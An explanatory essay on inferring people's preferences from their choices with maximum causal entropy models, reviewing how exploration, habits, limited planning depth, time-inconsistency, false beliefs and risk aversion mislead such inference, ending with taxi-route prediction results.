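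The same person may also seek uncertainty in some situations and avoid it in others. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people chose which of two options to learn about. They favoured the less certain one when they already knew a fair amount overall, but not when their overall uncertainty passed a certain threshold. A commuter might therefore seek out the one unfamiliar street in her own district but stick to the few streets she knows in a foreign city.

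Not every switch to a less familiar option counts as exploration. Paunov and colleagues point out that someone who switches only because the last result was disappointing can appear to be seeking information. They found this tendency throughout their sample, along with a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and had to model both before they could measure the effect of uncertainty.

### What a learner's choices reveal

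Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In their setting, she sees the reward of each action she takes, while the observer sees only the actions. The answer depends on what the observer can assume about how she learns.

One possible assumption is that she is a no-regret learner, which means that her average regret per trip shrinks towards zero as she makes more trips. Her regret after T trips is the reward she would have earned by always taking the best road, minus the reward she earned. This assumption allows any method of exploring, provided that the average reward she loses per trip becomes negligible.

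An observer can find out which action is best by watching such a learner. Before each trip, the observer only needs to guess that the best road is the one the learner took last time. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an observer who acts on these guesses has a total regret at most 1 higher than the learner's, because the observer copies every choice one trip late and only the first guess has no earlier choice to copy.

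If a person always takes the same action, an observer can't find out how much better it is than the others. Suppose she takes the motorway every day. She has no regret if the motorway is worth 1 and every other road 0, or if all the roads are equally good. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, so any method of estimating the rewards will stay wrong in at least one of them.

Under this assumption, a person who always takes the same road may still be indifferent between the two, but the longer she splits her trips evenly, the smaller the difference between the roads must be. If they differ by d, an even split gives her a regret of dT/2 after T trips. If her regret can't exceed √T, then d is at most 2/√T. That limit is 0.63 after 10 trips, 0.2 after 100 and 0.02 after 10,000, so an even split early in her learning is very little evidence that the roads are close.

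Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a stronger assumption to recover the sizes of the rewards. They assume that the learner applies the softmax rule to her current estimates at every step, with a fixed temperature, and that these estimates approach the true rewards fast enough for her average error to shrink to zero. The observer then recovers the differences between rewards by counting how often she has taken each action, taking the logarithms of the counts and multiplying by the temperature. The observer's average error also shrinks towards zero.

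The early trips distort the count for a while. Suppose she splits her first 20 trips evenly and then takes the better road 84 per cent of the time, which at temperature 1 corresponds to a true difference of 1.66. The observer's estimate is 1.22 after 100 trips and 1.61 after 1,000. The guarantee is also weaker when she rarely takes one of the roads, because a small error in a small frequency causes a large error in its logarithm.

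An information bonus that fades as she gains experience does no lasting harm to this method. The proof requires only that the numbers she feeds into the softmax rule converge on the true rewards. They don't have to be her honest opinions of the roads. A bonus that persists, as it might for a commuter whose roads keep changing, violates the proof's condition.

The condition on her temperature is harder to defend. The observer can measure how much worse the old-town road is only because she keeps taking it at a steady rate after she knows it is worse. If she chose randomly in order to learn, she should stop once she has learned enough, so her temperature should fall towards zero as the roads become familiar. She would then settle on the best road, and her choices would again show which road she prefers but not by how much.

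## What does the model infer from habits?

A commuter who settled on a route years ago may still take the motorway each morning out of habit, whichever road she would now prefer. In the maximum causal entropy model, her past trips affect today's choice only through her current state. An observer who uses the model therefore has to attribute all of her regularity to preference.

### An action that outlives its purpose

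Psychologists identify a habit by making the outcome of an action unattractive and seeing whether the action continues. In the original devaluation test, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let them eat pellets until they were full, or made them ill after eating some, and returned them to the lever. No pellets came out during the test, so the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing. After moderate training they pressed less than before, but after long training they kept pressing. It had become a habit that no longer depended on wanting the food.

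Suppose the commuter turns right into the old town because she likes to buy a pastry for breakfast at a bakery there, and then she loses her taste for pastry. If she still turns right, she has a habit. In the model's terms, the action value of turning right has fallen, but the probability that she turns right has not.

Many researchers treat habit as model-free learning, in which a person keeps a running average of the rewards that followed an action and doesn't consider what the action will lead to now. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, object that this average depends entirely on reward. Ten bad trips on the motorway would lower its average reward, but if habits grow with repetition, those trips would strengthen the habit of taking it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, cite two studies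 in which people's reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how they did on a devaluation test.

A habit also differs from perseveration, the tendency to repeat the last response whatever the situation. A driver who turns right because she has just turned right is perseverating, while a driver with a habit may turn right at one junction and left at the next every day.

### Habits are hard to produce in the laboratory

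Experimenters have struggled to create habits in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, for either one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group kept pressing for it. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the field in 2018, this was still the only published experiment in which longer training had made people less sensitive to a drop in a reward's value.

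De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments with 304 people in total, and longer training did not reliably strengthen habits in any of them. In two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks or loud noises, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the sources. Another used coins that lost their value. The last two repeated the snack experiment. In the first repeat, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times during training and the one-day group about 1,900, but devaluation affected both groups similarly. Both still pressed for the unwanted snack to some extent, so some habit may have been present after one day.

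*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some people may instead have kept pressing because they still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. The researchers replaced the snacks with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of their 107 students adjusted, and the length of training made no difference. Those who carried on tended to be people for whom the devaluation had not worked, and a reanalysis of two earlier studies found the same relationship. So an action that looks like a habit can be a choice of something the person still wants, and in that case an observer who infers a preference from it would be right.

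Time pressure makes habits easier to see. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), Rafei, Suddell and colleagues had 28 people practise responses to four pictures for six days, then swapped the correct responses for two of them. With less than half a second to prepare, people were right 89 per cent of the time on the unchanged pictures and 64 per cent on the swapped ones. With more than 1.1 seconds, they gave the old response to the swapped pictures 28 percentage points less often. In a parallel experiment that devalued an outcome instead, extra time made much less difference. The study had no group with little training, so some of the errors under time pressure may reflect trouble with the new responses rather than the strength of the old ones. A driver approaching a familiar junction has more than half a second to prepare, but she may still act from habit if she is thinking about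 something else.

Nebe and colleagues varied how often people made a choice separately from how much reward it brought. People formed stronger habits for the choices they had made more often, even in a task that offered no reward. But habit measures from different tasks did not match each other or people's reports of their everyday habits, so an observer can't apply a laboratory figure to a commuter, whose habit has also had far longer to form. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room.

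### Mistakes that people repeat

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) found something like a habit in tasks where people were trying to learn which actions were rewarded. The seven datasets covered 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In six of the datasets, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always truthful.

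The number of pictures in a block varied from two to six. A player can keep the answers for two pictures in mind, but with six she often can't and has to rely on a slower process. Researchers had assumed that this process was reinforcement learning, in which a wrong answer lowers the value of the key she pressed.

Each picture had two wrong keys, which let Collins check whether players learned from their errors. If a wrong answer counts against a key, a player's next error should usually be the one she has made less often before. This held in small blocks, but in blocks of six pictures the pattern disappeared in four of the five datasets that had such blocks. In two datasets it even reversed late in learning, with players tending to make the error they had already made more often. Extra randomness couldn't explain this, because enough of it to have this effect would have made players much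 less accurate than they were.

Models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning could not reproduce the repeated errors. They failed even when the slow process ignored wrong answers altogether, because memory still steered players away from past mistakes. Something had to pull players back towards them. The model that fitted best combined working memory with an association that grows with every press, right or wrong:

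H ← H + α (1 − H)

Here H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key, and α is a learning rate that can be lower after wrong answers. Suppose a link starts at 1/3 and α is 0.1. A wrong press raises the link to 0.40, whereas reinforcement learning would lower the key's value to 0.30. Each choice then comes from a mixture of the two processes:

P(key) = w · P_memory(key) + (1 − w) · P_habit(key)

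The weight w on memory shrinks once there are more pictures than the player can hold in mind. The same combination best fitted the seventh dataset, in which 34 players received misleading feedback on 8 or 23 per cent of trials.

Collins also tried adding policy compression, a theory in which people save memory by favouring the actions they use most across all situations. These versions fitted no better and did not reproduce the repeated errors. A likely reason is that each repeated error was specific to one picture, while policy compression favours the same keys for every picture.

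Collins calls the association process "habit-like" rather than a habit, and that caution is justified because players saw each picture only 10 to 15 times and nobody devalued an outcome. A model that combined memory, association and reinforcement learning also reproduced the errors, although it fitted less well, so the data don't rule out some reinforcement learning.

An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy would misjudge what these players value. Suppose a player has pressed one wrong key for a picture three times and the other wrong key once. At temperature 1, the observer infers that the first key is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more to her than the second, although both are worth nothing to her.

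### Credit for the wrong feature

People can also learn real values for features of an action that have no bearing on reward. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) studied such features in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 504, 158, 195 and 319 people. In the first, players chose between two coloured shapes or leaves, and only the colour affected the chance of a coin. The computer placed the colours on the left or right at random. Players knew this and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

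In some trials, neither colour had been on offer the time before, so the last result was of no use. Players still chose the same side again more often after a reward (47 or 48 per cent of the time) than after no reward (43 or 44 per cent). The effect did not fade in a second group, who played 600 rounds over three days. When location mattered and colour was irrelevant, players still learned values for the colours. Those who relied more on irrelevant features chose less accurately and earned less.

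This effect depends on reward, so it is not habit. It isn't perseveration either, because the researchers modelled that separately, and players in fact tended to switch sides whatever the result. Over a long record of the game, neither side is rewarded more on average, so the false values mostly look like noise and make the players' colour preferences seem weaker. Outside the laboratory, nobody randomises the irrelevant feature. If the commuter happens to use the left lane on quiet mornings, she may come to favour it even though she knows the lane makes no difference, and the observer will infer that she likes the left lane.

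### Adding a default to the model

An observer can represent a habit as a default, the probabilities P₀ with which the person would act if the options were equally good:

P(a | s) ∝ P₀(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/τ )

The formula has the same form as the one for thinking that takes effort, but the default P₀ describes what the person has done before. An observer who ignores the default again misjudges the difference in value between actions a and b by τ ln( P₀(a | s)/P₀(b | s) ).

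Suppose the commuter's default is 90 per cent motorway and 10 per cent old road, and the temperature is 1. If she values the roads equally, she takes the motorway on 90 per cent of mornings, and the observer infers that she prefers it by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If she comes to prefer the old road by the same amount, her preference cancels her habit, so she takes each road on half of mornings and the observer infers that she is indifferent.

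| Her actual preference for the old road | Mornings on the old road | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Prefers the motorway by 2.2 |
| 1 | 23% | Prefers the motorway by 1.2 |
| 2.2 | 50% | Indifferent |
| 3 | 69% | Prefers the old road by 0.8 |
| 4.4 | 90% | Prefers the old road by 2.2 |

The error is the same in every row, so an observer who knew the default could subtract it. That works only if habit and value combine by multiplication, as they do in this formula. In Collins's mixture, a fixed share of choices comes from habit, however much is at stake. Suppose the commuter follows a 90/10 habit favouring the motorway on half her mornings and always takes the old road on the rest. She then takes the motorway 45 per cent of the time, and the observer infers a preference of 0.2 for the old road, even if the commuter detests the motorway.

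### Where the default comes from

The simplest possibility is that the default depends on how often a person has made each choice before. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025), Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues had 70 people move a character four steps across a grid to collect a target number of points. The model that best explained their choices multiplied the value of each four-step sequence by a term based on how often the person had already used it. The strength of this repetition bias varied considerably between people. The researchers were not testing for habit as such, and they encouraged repetition by marking one sequence on the screen.

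A default based on past choices can make luck look like preference. Suppose a commuter likes two roads equally, and the default for each is proportional to one plus the number of times she has taken it. Her first choice is a coin toss, and she is then twice as likely to repeat it as to switch. Over the years, the share of her trips on each road settles at a level set by chance, with every level equally likely. One in five such commuters ends up taking one of the roads at least 90 per cent of the time, and an observer would infer that they prefer it by 2.2 or more.

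People may also repeat a whole route as a unit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, had 15 people make two choices in a row. The first choice led by chance to one of two slot machines, where the player made the second. When a pair of choices had paid off and a player repeated the first, she tended to repeat the second as well, even if she had landed at the other machine. They argue that a habit is a sequence of actions that a person selects as one unit in pursuit of a goal. A driver following such a sequence ignores what she has seen on the road since she set off, although the model assumes that she responds to it at every step. The observer also overcounts the evidence, because fifty trips with five turns each look like 250 choices when the driver may have made only 50.

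Policy compression offers a reason for having a default at all, since doing much the same thing everywhere saves memory. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (2021) gives the amount of information a policy requires as

I = Σ P(s) Σ π(a | s) log( π(a | s)/P(a) ), summing over states s and actions a

where P(s) is how often a situation comes up and P(a) is how often the person takes an action across all situations. I is zero if she acts the same way everywhere. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, show that the best policy within a limit on I is the default formula, with P(a) as the default.

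Suppose the motorway is better by 2 on dry mornings, which are 80 per cent of mornings, and the old road is better by 2 on wet ones. At temperature 1, the formula gives the motorway a default share of 89 per cent. She takes it on 98 per cent of dry mornings and 53 per cent of wet ones. Her policy uses about 0.2 bits of information a morning, compared with 0.72 for always taking the better road. An observer who looks only at wet mornings infers that she values the motorway 0.13 more than the old road, when it is worse by 2 on those mornings.

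Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned which of three keys was rewarded for each picture. People leaned towards the keys they used most overall, especially when one key could serve several pictures, when they had more to remember and when they had less time. Lai and Gershman report that models without compression could not explain these results, including one that combined working memory with reinforcement learning. They did not test Collins's later combination of memory and habit, so their findings contradict Collins less directly than they seem to. People may well have both kinds of default. An observer could estimate the default from policy compression by watching what the commuter does at other junctions, but a habit tied to one junction would not show up anywhere else.

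### What an old habit still reveals

Habits usually start for a reason. If the commuter began taking the motorway because she liked it, her habit is evidence that she liked it, and an observer who infers a preference from it may be roughly right.

Collins's simulations support this up to a point. A simulated player with only the association process chose at chance, because it strengthened whatever it happened to do. When a simple memory of recent rewards also guided the choices, the association process came to favour the better option, much as reinforcement learning would. A habit therefore carries information about preferences if a process that tracked outcomes also guided the choices while it formed. If roadworks forced the commuter onto the motorway for a year, her habit reflects the roadworks rather than her preferences. Players in Nebe and colleagues' experiment likewise formed their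 unrewarded habits by following instructions.

Even a habit that began as a free choice can mislead an observer about the strength of a preference. Suppose a driver has always preferred the motorway by 1.1, which without any habit would give a 75/25 split. If that split becomes her default, her preference adds to it, and she takes the motorway 90 per cent of the time. The observer infers a preference of 2.2, twice the true figure, because her preference enters the formula twice, once in the default and again in the value.

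Habits also reflect some preferences more than others. *Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation* (2018), which followed people taking vitamin C, suggests that pleasant or intrinsically motivating behaviour may become habitual after fewer repetitions. Believing that the vitamins were beneficial did not have this effect. If that holds for commuting, her habit would reveal more about which road she enjoys than which she thinks is better for her.

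The information also goes out of date when her circumstances or tastes change. Suppose her default follows her past choices, she has taken the motorway on 900 of 1,000 mornings, and she now prefers the old road by 2.2. On the first morning she is equally likely to take either. Each trip on the old road then slightly weakens her default towards the motorway, but after about 260 more mornings, roughly a year of commuting, she still takes the old road only 70 per cent of the time. The observer would by then infer a preference of 0.84, well under half the real one.

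## What if people plan only a few steps ahead or misjudge the odds?

A commuter with no habits can still take the worse road because she hasn't planned far enough ahead or is wrong about where it leads. The maximum causal entropy model excludes both, because it assumes she plans to the end of the trip and uses the same transition probabilities as the observer.

As Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out, earlier work took these probabilities to be the true ones. If she looks only h steps ahead and has her own estimates P̂ of the probabilities, she acts on different values:

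Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₋₁(s′), with V₀ = 0

Changing the temperature can't correct for this. The temperature is a positive number that divides the gap between two action values, so it can shrink or stretch the gap but never reverse it. If short foresight makes her rate the worse road higher, she takes that road more than half the time. A model with her true rewards gives that road a probability below half at every temperature, so the observer can match her choices only by changing the rewards.

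### A parking space three stretches away

Suppose the commuter makes a single choice between two routes, each three stretches long. The river road has a view worth 1 to her on the first stretch and nothing of value after that. The back road has nothing of value on its first two stretches, but the third ends at a free parking space worth 5 to her. If she planned the whole trip, she would compare 5 with 1 and, at temperature 1, take the back road 98 per cent of the time. But she plans only two stretches ahead, so she compares 0 with 1 and takes the back road 27 per cent of the time.

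An observer knows that the view is worth 1 and wants to find the weight θ on free parking. Under maximum causal entropy, the log-odds of the back road equal the difference in value:

ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1 = θ − 1

The observer therefore infers that θ is 0 and concludes that she doesn't care about free parking. The observer would infer the same if the space were worth 50 to her, because she never considers it when she chooses. A longer record would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

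Suppose that on half her mornings she sets out from a gym, where the same parking space is two stretches away and the alternative is worth nothing. From there she can foresee reaching the space, and she heads for it 99 per cent of the time. An observer who keeps the temperature at 1 and fits both kinds of morning together gets a weight of about 1.1. The fitted model predicts that she chooses the space on 52 per cent of mornings from home and 74 per cent from the gym, and both figures are badly wrong.

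An observer who also fits the temperature can match both splits exactly, with a temperature of 1/6 and a parking space worth 5/6. But this model implies that she values the space slightly less than the view, when she actually values it five times as much.

### How far ahead people look

The example assumes that she counts the unexamined part of the trip as worth nothing. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) found that people do something more sensible. They had 30 students make two choices in a row. Each choice led to one place 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to another, and the player ended up in one of four final states. Only one of the four held a point at any time, and the point moved after about five rounds.

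How a player responds to a surprise in this game shows how far she plans. Suppose her first choice leads where it usually does, her second leads somewhere unusual, and she finds the point there. If she plans both steps, she realises that her other first choice is more likely to lead back to that spot, so she switches. If she plans only one step, she attributes the point to the middle state she passed through and repeats her first choice.

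Players in both groups mixed the two strategies. The 15 who had 0.7 seconds for each choice relied more on one-step planning than the 15 who had two seconds. Players used a remembered average of what each state had led to in place of the steps they didn't examine. They showed clear preferences between the first choices, which earned nothing immediately. Keramati and colleagues note that players would have been indifferent between these choices if they had simply ignored everything after one step.

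A commuter who has used the back road for years may therefore remember that it ends well without thinking through the last stretch. If the free car park opened last week, her remembered value of the road doesn't yet include it, and the observer will make the mistake in the example.

People are especially likely to stop looking ahead when they come to a large loss. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 46 people moved between six boxes on a screen, trying to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. They had already learned the map and what each move paid or cost. Some moves cost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group, and some of these led to a move that paid 140 pence.

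A model that planned to the end rated people's actual choice above the alternative 77 per cent of the time. The best model did so 91 per cent of the time. It included some chance that people would stop their search at any move, a separate chance that they would stop after a large loss, and an attraction to boxes that had usually paid well. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People pruned their plans in this way about as much whether or not it cost them money.

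An observer could easily mistake pruning for a strong dislike of losses. Suppose a sequence of moves costs 70 pence and then pays 140, and the person has a 60 per cent chance of stopping her search at the loss and missing the gain. She values the sequence at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, so she would rather earn nothing. An observer who assumes she considers the whole sequence can reproduce the −14 only by counting the loss as 154 pence, and would then expect her to pay up to 154 pence to avoid a 70 pence loss with no gain after it. She would pay only up to 70. Huys and colleagues found that people weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gain, but the evidence for pruning remained after the analysis allowed for this.

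Pruning after losses was also stronger in people with more symptoms of depression, although all the participants were healthy. An observer who assumes full planning would conclude that these people care more about losing money.

### Experience, time and larger steps

People plan further ahead with practice. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023). They fitted a model that searches possible sequences of moves, ignores unpromising ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. The estimated depth of 30 players' plans grew by about a quarter of a move per session over five sessions. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, it grew by roughly one move over 100 games.

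Deeper planning accounted for only part of the improvement. Players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. In another experiment, players given 20 seconds a move planned more deeply than those given 5, but also overlooked more and played no better.

The fitted depths of four to six moves probably overstate how far ahead people look. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that their model plans the later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. The fitted depth still grew with practice when they tried other rules for stopping the search, so the growth is better established than the depth itself.

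How far people plan ahead also depends on the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) had people play a phone game in which they traced a path through a grid to collect gems, without crossing the same point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solves some of the puzzles, while others need a plan covering up to eight gems. People adjusted how far they planned to what the puzzle demanded. For games that people have never played, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes a shallower search than the one in its model of experts, which looks about five moves ahead. An observer who measures a commuter's foresight on her usual route therefore can't assume that she plans as far ahead in a city she is visiting.

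People can also reach a distant goal with a short plan if each step is large. A driver may think "get to the station, then to the bridge" without considering the individual turns. Cundy and Filan tested this idea on Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. In their model, a player can choose either a single click or a whole plan for reaching a familiar article, such as the one on the United States. The model fitted best with about 150 familiar articles. Using it to pick a player's target from two candidates gave the right answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent when the model had only single clicks. In the single-click model, changing the temperature had almost no effect on the fit.

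They also simulated a taxi driver who planned routes through familiar places. An observer who assumed that the driver planned turn by turn became more convinced with each trip that the driver's true reward function was wrong. After five trips, this observer gave the true reward function a probability of less than 0.03, while an observer who allowed for familiar places, without knowing which ones the driver used, gave it 0.55.

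### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

If foresight varies with the situation, an observer can try to infer it along with the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does this using records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Earlier evidence suggested that a limited horizon might be enough, since a ten-step horizon predicts routes in large-scale map data at least as well as an infinite one.

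The researchers started from an adversarial method, which builds on the same softmax behaviour as maximum causal entropy. They train one network to distinguish people's recorded actions from those of a simulated planner, and derive the reward from that network's scores. They train the planner to earn that reward, which makes its actions harder to tell from people's. The standard version of the method plans over an infinite horizon.

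Kim and colleagues instead trained four planners that share one reward. Each planner added up the reward over a fixed number of steps, which was 2, 3, 5 or 10 for the road crossing and between 12 and 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for the highway. It used a learned estimate for the reward beyond those steps, much as Keramati and colleagues' players used remembered values. Kim and colleagues then froze the planners and fitted another network that sets how much weight each one gets in each state.

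The models were tested on maps and traffic scenarios that were not in the training data. Accuracy here is the share of people's actions that matched the model's most probable action.

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One limited depth throughout | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mix of depths that varies by state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
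| Direct copying of actions, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Letting planning depth vary by state raised accuracy by about 0.10 on the road and 0.09 on the highway compared with an infinite horizon. Only part of this gain came from varying the depth; on the road, a single limited depth already accounted for most of it. The fairest comparison is with the mix that stays fixed within an episode, because it uses the same planners. Compared with that mix, varying depth by state raised accuracy by 0.030 on the road and 0.043 on the highway.

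Simulated pedestrians also behaved more like real ones when their planning horizon varied with their state. With an infinite horizon, they stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than real pedestrians, and state-dependent foresight reduced that gap to 4.9 points.

Better imitation doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right, since the most accurate model in the table has no reward. The infinite-horizon and state-dependent methods also inferred similar rewards, with an average correlation of about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. Training the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 on the road and 0.83 to 0.88 on the highway. The large gain in accuracy therefore came mostly from how the planners used the reward. Perhaps the infinite horizon hadn't distorted the reward much in these tasks, but both methods may also share an error that comparing them wouldn't detect.

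The inferred depths are also hard to interpret. On the highway, Kim and colleagues measured how much each driver's depth changed near another car, but this measure was only weakly reproducible between training runs. After they controlled for task score, its correlation with impulsiveness was 0.42. The corresponding correlation on the road was −0.25 and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest a more direct test in which the same person is put under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls.

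### Changing her mind on the way

A person may look far enough ahead and still abandon her plan. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather wait 31 days for $110 than 30 days for $100. In hyperbolic discounting, the usual model of this pattern, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds this model into a method for inferring preferences.

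In their example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Suppose the doughnut gives her a reward of 6 at once and −4 a step later, while the café gives her 1 at once and 4 a step later. The total is 2 for the doughnut and 5 for the café. With k = 1, her discounted values are as follows.

| Where she is | Doughnut shop | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 4 steps from the shop and 6 from the café | 0.53 | 0.64 |
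| One step from the shop and 3 from the café | 1.67 | 1.05 |

She prefers the café when she leaves home and the doughnut when she is near the doughnut shop. Standard models use exponential discounting, under which three steps of progress would multiply both values by the same factor, so her ranking could never change. An observer who assumes this has to treat either the walk towards the café or the visit to the shop as a mistake.

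Someone who knows that a shop tempts her may take a longer route to avoid it. An observer who leaves temptation out of the model might conclude that she prefers the longer route for its own sake.

Evans and colleagues' method considers preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise together. In one simulated record, a person goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The method gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts. The method's conclusion is tentative, and it depends on how likely the observer initially thought noisy behaviour was.

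The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain the two walks. People rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. This shows that the method's inferences about others roughly match people's, but not that its account of the walker is correct.

### Wrong ideas about where an action leads

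The walker may also have taken the long route to reach a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. An observer who assumes she knew would miss her liking for noodles.

A false belief can even reverse the sign of an inferred preference. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 in a jam, and it jams one morning in ten, so it averages 23 minutes. The old road always takes 30. Each minute of driving lowers the commuter's utility by 0.1, but she thinks the motorway jams every other morning and expects it to take 35 minutes. At temperature 1 she takes the motorway only 38 per cent of the time. The observer uses the true odds and sees her avoiding a road that is 7 minutes faster on average. If minutes are the only feature, the observer infers that each minute of driving raises her utility by 0.07, as if she enjoyed driving.

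Reddy and colleagues assume that a person follows the maximum causal entropy policy for the world as she imagines it. They first infer what she believes about the effects of her actions by watching her do tasks with known rewards. They then use those beliefs, which may be false, to infer her reward in a new task. In a simulated grid, maximum causal entropy inference failed to recover the reward when it used the true dynamics, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred beliefs explained players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

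The method needs several tasks with known rewards. With only one task, the observer could explain any action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight to her goal. The method also assumes that her beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it confusing, but not for someone who is learning quickly.

People can also have wrong beliefs because they forget. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who has mislaid her phone and whose memory of where she last used it has faded. She searches sensibly given what she remembers, but the places she looks make no sense to an onlooker who assumes her memory is perfect. The onlooker might decide that she has some other reason to visit the kitchen. In maze simulations, the paper's method recovered how forgetful a simulated person was in fewer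 than 100 steps. The researchers gave the method the layout of the maze and the general form that forgetting takes, and haven't yet tested it on people.

### When she knows the odds but dislikes the risk

The commuter who avoids the motorway may have no false beliefs. Perhaps she knows that it jams one morning in ten, but a jam would make her miss a meeting, and she minds that as much as two extra hours of driving. The motorway then has a penalty of 2.3 for the average driving time plus 1.2 for the risk of missing the meeting, or 3.5 in total, compared with 3 for the old road. The difference is again 0.5, so she takes the motorway 38 per cent of the time, the same as the commuter who thinks it jams every other morning.

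The recursion averages over possible outcomes, so it treats a road that varies between 20 and 50 minutes like a steady road with the same average, unless a feature in the reward distinguishes them. If minutes are the only feature, the observer again infers that this commuter enjoys driving. Adding a feature for missed meetings corrects the inference about her. But the observer would then wrongly infer that the commuter with the false belief also dreads missing meetings, when he doesn't mind missing them.

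Attitudes to risk probably matter in practice. In the two-player games that Zhu, Peterson and colleagues studied, the models that predicted best all allowed for risk aversion. The players could see every payoff, whereas a commuter has to estimate how often the motorway jams. An observer could find out whether risk aversion or a wrong estimate explains her choices by telling her the true figure. If she believes it and had overestimated jams, she will start taking the motorway 67 per cent of the time. If she believes it but is worried about her meeting, she will carry on as before.

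## How well does the model fit real demonstrations?

The model has been most successful at predicting which roads people take. However, an observer can correctly predict that a commuter will avoid the motorway even if he misunderstands why she avoids it.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, learned route preferences from over 25 taxi drivers, who had driven more than 100,000 miles between them. The researchers represented the roads around Pittsburgh as a network of over 300,000 segments, with 900,000 possible moves between them. The features included each segment's length, speed limit and road class, and the type of turn. The model used the same small set of feature weights for every destination, so every trip helped to estimate them.

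The study used the older, non-causal method, which makes little difference here because a driver who turns into a street always ends up in that street. The uncertainty was in the traffic, which the study represented by the expected travel time on each road segment. If a driver saw a queue and went round it, this version of the model could only treat the detour as noise.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues compared drivers' actual routes with the routes several methods predicted.

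| Method | Distance that matched | Trips with at least a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning chooses weights that make the driver's own route clearly better than any other, and does not allow for random choice. Maximum entropy did best, but the Boltzmann-rational model improved on the fastest route by about three quarters as much. The gap was wider in the probabilities of whole routes, where the average log-probability of the route a driver took was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the Boltzmann-rational model. If these are natural logarithms, maximum entropy typically gave that route nearly three times the probability.

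Better features helped more than the choice between these two models. When the researchers added the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion, the match rose to 82.6 per cent of distance and 61 per cent of trips. They also tried predicting each turn from how often drivers with similar destinations had made it before, but this matched only about 62 per cent of distance, worse than assuming everyone takes the fastest route. Even 100,000 miles of driving contain few examples of drivers at a given junction heading for a given destination, whereas a weight on tight turns applies everywhere.

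### Google Maps

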